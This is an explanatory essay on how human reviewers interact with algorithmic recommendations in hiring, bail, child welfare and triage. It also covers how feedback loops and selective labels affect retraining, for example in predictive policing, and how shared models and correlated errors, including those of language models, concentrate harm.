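| Simulated AI's recommendations | Chance that the participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
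| Favoured white candidates 74% of the time | 75% |
| Favoured white candidates 26% of the time | 25% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% |
| Always favoured non-white candidates | 9% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Even some who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices towards them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

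The experiment's design made it easy to follow the AI. The four candidates were similarly good, so following it never meant choosing a worse one, and most participants had little or no hiring experience. A recruiter who sees real differences between applicants has more reason to go against the AI, so the experiment is most relevant to choices between similarly qualified applicants.

Professionals resisted more in a study by the European Commission's research centre, but this did not remove the bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that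 favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They didn't follow either closely, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the grades were far apart. Their own preferences affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to use a model's advice algorithm aversion, rather than automation bias. Yet even this weak influence was enough to reverse the gender bias. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

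### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score influences experienced reviewers in real decisions. Admissions officers at a highly selective US university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. They trained one on one year of past applications and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applicants, they randomly chose which model's score to show.

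The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, with an average difference of about two points. This disagreement indicates how uncertain each score is, but the officers saw only one score, with no indication of its uncertainty. The experiment therefore tests whether an arbitrary choice between models changes decisions. It can't show how reviewers respond to a warning that a score is unreliable.

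When the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when shown the higher score and 4.0% when shown the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the models disagreed more. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But because officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants, a one-point effect would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, so the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants.

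The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but discounted small differences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also provides little evidence about a bias that both models share. Both learned from the same university's past decisions, and if both scored a group too low, swapping one score for the other would not show whether officers corrected the error.

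### When reviewers overrule the model

Overriding a model improves decisions only if reviewers do it in the right cases. In the United States, bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that, in the setting it studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The researchers estimated these results indirectly, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

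In NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk defendants. The judges had information that the algorithm didn't use, including details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health, but this evidently didn't guarantee good overrides.

Overrides can also be unfair. Kentucky gave its judges recommendations based on risk scores. A 2019 study by Alex Albright found that judges imposed harsher conditions than recommended more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. The Intercept (2020) reports that the difference arose among defendants with moderate risk scores, when judges overrode the recommendations and set cash bail.

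Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a mistake harms a judge less when the judge can share the blame with the algorithm. If so, showing judges that a model is inaccurate might not stop them from following it.

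In other places, reviewers have narrowed gaps. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied call screeners who used a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children's investigation rates, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Lee and colleagues also summarise research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that hotline workers were less likely to follow a child-welfare score when the system displayed it incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

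Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found a similar pattern in data on 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company. They divided the selection rate for women in its CV database by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.81 when recruiters searched alone, and 0.85 when they looked at the AI's list before searching. But recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed in other ways. The ratios also compare all women and men with available CVs, not equally qualified ones, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

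### What seems to make review work

Researchers have proposed several conditions that might explain why review helps in some places and not in others. In the studies described here, they deliberately varied only one of these, the reviewer's freedom to disagree, and the rest are conjectures.

Grimon and Mills think it helped that Colorado's workers knew about the current allegation, while the model's score was based only on past records. This is plausible, but every team in the trial had that information, so the trial couldn't test whether it helped. The bail judges also had extra information and mostly used it badly.

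Wilson and colleagues gave every participant four minutes, to imitate the pace of real résumé screening, so their experiment can't show whether people would imitate the model less if they had more time. In Colorado, the score helped most in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but those cases were probably harder to begin with, so the extra time may not have caused the benefit.

The Colorado teams had to decide unanimously, which may have made it harder for one person's deference or prejudice to decide a case. Fairness improved more in larger teams on some measures, but harm to children did not clearly differ by team size. Grimon and Mills did not assign team sizes at random or compare the teams with workers deciding alone.

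Workers in the Colorado trial knew that the score summarised a family's history, and supervisors still remembered this when the trial ended. Grimon and Mills believe this helped workers judge what to add. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study also knew what their AI took into account, yet they followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. Knowing what a score leaves out may be more useful, because the reviewer can then look for it. A reviewer can't work out from a general warning about bias which recommendations to reject.

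In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how freely people disagree with an AI by changing how it worded its advice. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and choose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied each man's race and religion. Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw either an instruction, such as to call the police, or only a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence.

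The table shows the results for participants who had no AI or a biased one. Each number is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of calling the police for one group of men with the odds for another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.54 means that if participants called the police for 50% of white men, they would do so for about 61% of Black men in the same situation.

| | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
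|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians:** Black men compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| **Clinicians:** Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| **Non-experts:** Black men compared with white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| **Non-experts:** Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. Despite their professional experience, clinicians were about as susceptible to these instructions as other people. When the same underlying model gave a flag instead, neither group showed significant bias.

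The flags may have worked partly because participants gave them less weight. Clinicians still responded to flags from an unbiased model, but non-experts showed no clear response to flags from either model. An organisation that softens its model's advice may therefore lose some of the benefit when the advice is good. Adam and colleagues also stated each man's race, which may have made participants more cautious, and they used written cases, so nobody was in real danger.

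## How decisions become the next training data

An organisation may later retrain its model on its reviewers' decisions. The original model, which may have learned from biased labels, influenced which cases reviewers examined closely, so it helped create the records used to train the new one.

### Outcomes that nobody records

A benefits office finds fraud only where someone investigates, and an office that dismisses a complaint rarely learns whether it was true. This is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because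 they expect no recovery, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the known outcomes estimates how likely fraud is in a claim that somebody already found suspicious. Its users may wrongly assume that the estimate applies to any claim.

This can also make the model look better than it is. The table uses invented numbers for a fraud model and two equally honest groups of claimants.

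| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 250 | 250 |
| Claims the model flags | 200 | 800 |
| Fraud that investigators find | 60 | 240 |
| Fraud that nobody finds | 190 | 10 |
| **True false negative rate** | 76% | 4% |
| **False negative rate in the office's records** | 0% | 0% |

The model catches 60% of fraud, and nearly all the fraud it misses is in group A. The records hide this because they include only fraud that the model flagged, so the model seems to catch all of it. Precision also looks fair, at 30% in both groups.

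Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove a general version of this for decisions such as loans, where the lender sees outcomes only for people it accepts. The equal opportunity standard, for instance, compares groups by how often members who would repay get a loan. Among accepted applicants that rate is always 100%, so the measured gap between groups is always zero. With two other fairness measures, the gap can be zero among accepted applicants but not among all applicants.

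*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that the records cannot determine a model's average error, or any gap between groups that depends on true outcomes, without further assumptions. More data of the same kind doesn't change this. Standard corrections assume that every case had some chance of getting a label, which is false if staff always dismiss a certain kind of case.

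How the office treats the 9,000 claims that nobody checked affects what the next fraud model learns. If it counts them as honest, the fraud rate seems to be 1.2% in group A and 4.8% in group B, which could lead the new model to flag group B even more. If it leaves them out, the rate is 30% in both groups, but the new model learns nothing about the kinds of claim that the old one did not flag. The office could also check some of the 9,000 claims at random, as DWP does.

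### Drug policing in Oakland

Most research on how decisions become training data is about policing. Police find many crimes only where they patrol, and predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that officers can go there. The algorithm of one large US vendor, PredPol, draws on earthquake models. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same small area, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks.

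In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was roughly even across the city and between racial groups, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

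That result shows a model repeating old bias without feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data each day. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it already targeted.

The 20% figure and the accuracy of the drug-use estimates are both assumptions. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* states that the feedback result does not depend on those estimates. Even if the records were representative at first, they would stop being representative once the algorithm directed the patrols.

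### Two districts and one officer

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the mechanism with an urn model from probability theory. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

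Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, but the record stands at 6 to 4 because police used to visit A more. The officer now goes to A 60% of the time, so the next find comes from A with a probability of 0.6. The expected share of red balls after that find is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The expected share stays at 60% after every later find. In any single run, the share drifts up or down before settling, and its final value follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. District A gets more than half of the visits in about 75% of runs. A longer starting record makes the error harder to correct. If the record starts at 600 to 400, A's share ends within about three points of 60% in roughly 95% of runs. If the officer picked a district at random each day, the record would approach the correct 50%.

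Many organisations send all their visits to the top of the list instead of spreading them like this. If the officer always goes to the district with more recorded crime, A's count rises from 6 while B's stays at 4. The record will eventually reach 96 to 4, and every new find will seem to confirm that the officer was right to go to A.

Suppose the true rates differ slightly, so that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Ensign and colleagues prove that if visits follow the record, as in the original urn, B eventually gets nearly all of them, although a split proportional to the true rates would give it only about 52%. B's small advantage compounds because each extra crime found there leads to more visits, which find more crime.

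However, "eventually" can mean a very long time. On average, whenever A's count grows by 1%, B's grows by about 1.1%. If the record starts at 600 to 400, the officer would have to make roughly 650,000 visits in total across both districts before B drew level. The process is much faster when the rates differ more and the model forgets old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the officer was going almost entirely to the first area, which should have had 56.7% of the visits.

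Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the record regardless of where the officer goes. If these reports and the crimes the officer finds count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of visits in the long run, which is still too many but far below 100%. The formula assumes that residents of both areas report crime in proportion to its true rate.

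Their correction is to discard finds from a district in proportion to how often the officer goes there. If 90% of visits go to A, the police discard 90% of the finds from A and 10% of those from B. The chances of adding a ball are then

district A: 0.9 × A's true rate × 0.1

district B: 0.1 × B's true rate × 0.9

The factor of 0.09 is the same for both, so the record grows in proportion to the true rates. Reported crimes don't need this correction. The police could apply it without changing the software, since it only filters the data that go in. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm over a simulated year, the predictions were noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

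The correction assumes that an officer who visits a district finds crime at its true rate. If officers search people more aggressively in A than in B, the corrected record will still overstate crime in A. The correction also requires some visits to each district. If every visit goes to A, the police will discard everything they find and learn nothing about B.

### Policing beyond the urn

Semsar, Waters and colleagues built a more detailed simulation for *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026). They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older approach that maps where recorded crime is densest. They assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance between them. They tried eight settings, varying the number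 of officers, the types of crime and whether the public reported any crimes.

Both approaches concentrated officers over time. PredPol was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average shares of officers sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol also amplified bias faster and might therefore do worse in the long run. But on the same measure, maps based on only the last month of crime changed fastest in five settings, so the ranking depends on the measure used. When the simulation used records of all types of crime, the loop tended to send more officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac's study would suggest. The simulation treated the city's crime records as complete and accurate, so it couldn't detect existing bias in them.

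Evidence from real policing is scarcer. Unlike Lum and Isaac, the news organisation The Markup (2021) analysed predictions that PredPol had actually made. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports that the analysis found the software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. This is evidence of unequal targeting, but not that a feedback loop made it worse.

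*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, randomly assigned to come from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The officers didn't know which. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled in the algorithm's target areas, but more crime occurred there too, and arrests per crime were no higher.

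This is reassuring about one use of the software, but it doesn't refute the urn model. The algorithm used records of burglaries and car crimes, which are mostly reported by victims, rather than drug arrests. The trial compared it with an analyst who may also have been biased. The two methods took turns in the same divisions, so the trial could not show the effect of using either one for years with records from its own patrols. Two of the researchers had co-written the paper that described the algorithm.

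### Five kinds of feedback loop

The urn shows only one way a decision can affect later ones. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five, based on what the decision changes. The examples here are from sorting and escalation.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes back | A phone line keeps misdirecting callers with a certain accent, and they stop calling |
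| Individual | The person's real situation | A patient ranked too low gets sicker while waiting and is more urgent at the next visit |
| Feature | What the file says about the person | A child-welfare investigation finds nothing, but the contact raises the family's next risk score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A patient flagged as likely to need intensive care gets early treatment and never needs it |
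| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | A fraud office learns the truth only about claims it investigates |

Several feedback loops can operate at once. When a warning leads to care that prevents a patient from getting worse, the loop is complete only if the hospital reuses that outcome, for instance to retrain its model. The new model may then treat the successful warning as a false alarm and give similar patients lower scores.

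Feedback loops can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends an item to two groups of users. In one version, which had a feature loop, the site at first underestimated the second group's interest. Accurate new information about the users then corrected their files, and the bias disappeared.

In the version with a model loop, the site learned only from users who had received the recommendation. Its errors soon vanished for the first group, which was more interested on average, but lasted much longer for the second. The errors for the second group eventually shrank because random variation led the site to recommend the item to a few people in that group. In the sampling version, users left if they got no recommendation, and the second group fell from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89.

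A loop is therefore more likely to correct an error when accurate information keeps arriving about the people the model misjudged. Deterrence can also help correct errors. Pagan and colleagues describe a model in which violations fall at sites that inspectors visit and rise at sites they neglect. Inspectors would then find fewer violations at their usual sites, but they would notice the rise elsewhere only if they sometimes visited the neglected sites or someone reported the violations.

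### Retraining when outcomes are missing

Recent work tries to keep decisions fair over many rounds even though some outcomes stay hidden. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues use a second model to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If the gap of interest is the difference between two groups in the share who would repay, then

measured gap = true gap + (*r*₁ × *e*₁ − *r*₀ × *e*₀)

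Here *r* is the share of a group that the lender rejects, and *e* is the average error of the guesses about those people. A lender that only tries to shrink the measured gap may end up exploiting errors in the guesses. The paper's method, SELLF, also encourages the lender to accept a wider range of people, which gives the second model better evidence about those the lender rejects.

In a lending simulation, the target was a gap of at most 0.05 between groups in the share of creditworthy applicants who got loans. SELLF achieved 0.03, while methods that used data only from accepted applicants had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. The smaller gap meant a lower reward for the lender, 1,246 compared with 1,625 for a method that only maximised reward. Both started with 1,000. In a simulation of school admissions, no method met the target. SELLF's gap was 0.12, the same as that of a competing method that had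 access to every true outcome.

SELLF assumes that people respond to decisions in a stable way and that every kind of rejected applicant had some chance of acceptance earlier. The second condition resembles the urn's requirement that every district get some visits. SELLF still met the lending target when the researchers partly broke this condition by always rejecting the least promising applicants. They took the starting populations from real data but invented how people's circumstances changed.

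*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same researchers, proves that a lender who repeatedly retrains only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the best model as the available range of models allows, even if nobody reacts to the lender's decisions. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay, but the lender's first model accepts only one type, who make up 10% of applicants. They all repay, so retraining strengthens the model's preference for that type. The other 90% are rejected, so the training data never shows that they would have repaid too.

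Their alternative keeps rejected applicants in the data and prepares for the worst plausible outcome for each, estimating what is plausible from similar people who were accepted at some point. In a simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method stayed closer than its competitors to a model with access to all outcomes. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped. But their method requires the lender to know how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants, which the lender can't learn from accepted applicants alone. The researchers also tried estimating this from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

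### Simulating a system before using it

An organisation can also look for harmful feedback loops before it builds a system. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. Developers list their design choices and the facts about the world they are unsure of, such as how far a default lowers someone's credit score. The tool repeatedly simulates many combinations of these, then estimates which ones affect long-term fairness most.

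In its policing example, a measure of how unequally predicted hotspots fell across districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% on average. The share of crimes discovered outside the hotspots explained 69% of the variation between combinations, and discovering more of these crimes made the outcome fairer. In an example about opioid risk scores, which doctors use when they prescribe painkillers, the average gap between men and women grew from 0.25% to 2.9%, and almost all of the variation came from the type of model.

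Less intuitively, in the lending example, a rule that maximised the bank's profit led to smaller gaps in approval rates over time than one designed for equal opportunity. This agrees with earlier theoretical work on lending. A loan that someone can't repay lowers their credit score, so a rule that looks fairer today can leave a group less able to borrow later.

She and her colleagues did not check these forecasts against real systems, and they took their assumptions about how people respond from earlier studies. They found that their policing results agreed with those of Ensign and colleagues, but both sets of results came from simulations. Her team suggests that organisations keep comparing the simulation with what happens after launch and revise it when the two differ.

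## Why one repeated error differs from many separate human errors

Retraining can carry an error from one year's records into the next year's model. An organisation that relies on one model also spreads an error across all the cases it receives on the same day. The people who used to sort those cases made mistakes too, often more of them, but they didn't all make the same ones.

### Bias and noise in the same judgments

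Suppose a patient belongs at triage level 2. Five nurses read the chart and assign levels 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Their average is level 3, so on the whole they rate the patient one level less urgent than they should. That average error is their bias. They also disagree with one another, and the spread of their judgments around their own average is noise. A standard formula in statistics adds the two:

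mean squared error = bias² + variance of the judgments

The nurses' squared errors are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 4, which average 1.4. Bias accounts for 1.0 of that and noise for 0.4.

If a model replaces the nurses and gives every such patient level 3, its mean squared error is 1.0, so it is more accurate than the nurses and exactly as biased. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would have good reason to switch. Some patients would gain because the model would never assign level 4, but it would also never assign the correct level 2, as one in five nurses used to do.

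Human noise can be very large. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021), so for many authors the result depended on which committee read the paper.

Noise cancels out on average, but it still harms individuals. If one nurse ranks a patient too low and another ranks a different patient too high, the average is right but both patients are ranked wrongly. However, noise doesn't keep pushing the same group down.

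### How much averaging removes

Suppose *k* judges each make an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one judge's error tells you nothing about another's. If *r* is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the sum of their errors has *k* terms of σ², one for each judge, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

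variance of the average error = σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*]

Adding judges shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error as a multiple of the standard deviation of a single judge's error.

| Correlation between judges' errors | 1 judge | 5 judges | 50 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
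| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Averaging the verdicts of 50 independent judges removes most of the error. If their errors correlate at 0.9, adding the other 49 judges to the first removes only 5% of it. Arbuzov calculates the equivalent number of independent judges as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*], where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between their biases. Twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they trained together, reduce bias only as much as about 1.1 independent ones would. Averaging still reduces their noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel's verdicts look steady even though they are nearly as biased as any single member's.

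Hospitals and benefits offices rarely average several opinions on one case, but the formula still matters for the group as a whole. If a hospital divides its female patients among 50 nurses, each with an independent lean for or against women, the average treatment of women will be off by only about a seventh of a typical nurse's lean. If a single model assesses all of them instead, its full lean affects the whole group.

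Nurses' biases are not independent, because nurses go to similar schools and learn the same customs on the ward. The triage records from Bordeaux and Boston both showed a slight bias against women. Averaging over more nurses would not remove the bias they share. Training a model on 50 nurses' decisions averages away most of their personal biases and leaves the shared one, so the model differs from one nurse picked at random. Such a model may treat a group no worse, on average, than the nurses did.

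But the cut-off can make the bias worse. In the earlier chest-pain example, the model learned to score the men at 0.7 and the women at 0.6. If the hospital escalates everyone above 0.65, it escalates all the men and none of the women. Real patients differ in many ways besides sex, so the split would be less clean. But the nurses escalated 60 of the 100 women, partly because of who happened to be on duty, and a model that removes the variation between nurses also removes a woman's chance of getting one who would escalate her case.

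### One person and five offices

Someone who needs help may ask for it in several places. Suppose 10,000 people who are entitled to help each apply to five offices, and each office wrongly refuses 20% of them.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by no office | 3,277 | 4,449 | 8,000 |
| Refused by one to four offices | 6,720 | 5,525 | 0 |
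| Refused by all five | 3 | 26 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a second office repeats the first one's mistake | 20% | 31% | 100% |

The offices make 10,000 wrong refusals in every column. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, but if they share one model, it is 0.2. An auditor who checked each office's error rate separately would see no difference.

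The middle column shows human offices that share a prejudice. They refuse 35% of one half of the applicants and 5% of the other half, but otherwise decide independently. The shared prejudice multiplies the number of people refused by every office by about eight, and nearly all of them come from the disadvantaged half. So human judgment doesn't guarantee a fresh chance, and it differs from a shared model in degree. The difference is large in this example, because the shared model multiplies the number by more than 600. Real systems would mostly fall in between, since offices that use the same model may give it different information about the same person.

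An appeal is useful because the second opinion might differ from the first, but it can't differ much if the second office runs the same model on the same file. Sending the case to a person helps more, unless that person has seen the score and is inclined to follow it.

A single fault in a model also affects more people as the model handles more cases. A prejudiced insurance adjuster harms only the customers whose claims that adjuster handles. The US insurer State Farm handles about 24,000 claims a day, according to Huskey and Wynn's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), part of a lawsuit discussed below. A model fault that wrongly delayed 1% of those claims would delay 240 a day. A large staff with the same error rate would delay just as many, but for many different reasons, whereas the model's delays would all come from one fault and one repair could end them.

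### When many organisations use the same model

Farmers who plant a single crop risk losing everything to one disease. By analogy, researchers speak of algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Wiessner, 2026) describes a case involving this kind of arrangement. Workday sells human-resources software to other companies, and the plaintiffs say that it unlawfully screened out job applicants at those companies. The claims are going ahead but have not been proven.

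In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan review the main objections to monoculture. One comes from a model that Raghavan published with Jon Kleinberg in 2021. As Hedden and Raghavan summarise it, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each firm can use its own ranking algorithm or a more accurate public one. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does better with the public algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people on average if both kept their own.

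In an invented example, three candidates apply, and each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely. If the two firms share one ranking, they hire its top two candidates and correctly leave out the weakest 57% of the time. If each firm has its own independent and equally accurate ranking, they leave out the weakest 60% of the time. They also miss the best candidate 12% of the time instead of 14%. The second firm's ranking adds new information, which can partly make up for the first one's mistakes. A shared algorithm doesn't add this information even if it is slightly more accurate, so choosing it can be sensible for each firm yet leave both worse off.

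Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman are more concerned with the people who get turned away. As Hedden and Raghavan report it, they worry that a person rejected by one algorithm will face the same algorithm at every other firm. They think this is wrong even if the rejected people have no sex, race or other recognised characteristic in common. An algorithm may mark people down for some arbitrary feature of their files, and being refused every job for a bad reason is much more serious than being refused one. The writer Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Kyle Behm, who applied for job after job and was always rejected. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly picked up on a mental health condition.

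### Does sharing a model shut out more people?

Hedden and Raghavan think this objection fails, at least for hiring. If firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate from one shared list, the runner-up for the first job gets the second, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. The five-office table seems to contradict this, but they would reply that a fixed pass mark for every firm assumes more jobs exist when the algorithms differ.

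The paper also responds to the argument that one algorithm is more likely than 90 to shut out a whole group. A single algorithm could rank all ten members of a group at the bottom, and 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to all do so. But with separate algorithms, people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Someone could come second on all 90 lists and still not get a job. If nobody knows anything about how the algorithms rank people, any ten candidates are equally likely to be left without jobs under either arrangement. Sharing one algorithm is worse if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against one group or another, and safer if none of them does.

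This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture shuts out entire groups, but a group can lose a lot without being shut out entirely. If each firm's algorithm has an independent bias, some for the group and some against, the biases roughly cancel out over 90 firms, while one shared bias affects all 90 jobs. That follows from the variance formula. The shared algorithm might equally favour the group, so the argument shows that monoculture is riskier for the group, not worse on average. And if the firms' algorithms all learned the same prejudice from similar records, using 90 of them gives little protection.

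Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year, because any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. This argument is more convincing for job applicants than for, say, families whose child-welfare scores depend mainly on their past contact with the agency, which they can't undo.

### Fraud checks and urgent care

The reply about fixed jobs works because a candidate who takes a job leaves the pool, and the next firm has to move down the list. Sorting systems often don't remove people this way. After one agency checks someone for fraud, the next can check them again. An agency with a fixed cut-off, like the one in DWP's advances model, also doesn't have to pick a set number of people. The case that Hedden and Raghavan set aside as unrealistic for hiring is therefore ordinary in fraud detection.

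The five-office table also describes 10,000 honest people dealing with five agencies if "refused" is read as "wrongly flagged". With independent errors, 6,723 of them are flagged at least once. With one shared model, only 2,000 are, but all five agencies flag every one of them. If a flag only delays someone by a day, it may not matter much how the flags are distributed, though spreading them around seems fairer. If a flag stops a payment, five at once could leave a household with no income, and I expect most people would prefer independent errors.

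Emergency triage falls between the two. A hospital can assign triage level 2 to every patient who needs it, so when the model scores a patient too low, that patient loses out and no one else gains a place. If the patient tries another hospital the next day, the same model may make the same mistake. But beds and doctors are limited, and where several hospitals fill a fixed number of beds from one regional list, each admitted patient leaves the pool. The reply then works as it does for jobs, but it covers only how many people miss out, not whether the sickest patients get the beds.

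### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying models from different suppliers protects people only if the models err on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| | First set (Helm) | Second set (Hugging Face) |
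|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models picked at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between them. If the trend has continued, today's stronger models may make even more similar mistakes than the ones in this study.

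Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. Models from different companies tended to differ from the human ratings in similar ways, with a typical correlation of about 0.65 between any two models' differences. By Arbuzov's formula, 20 models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. This probably overstates how much the models' errors overlap, because any mistake in a human rating shows up as the same apparent error in all 20 models.

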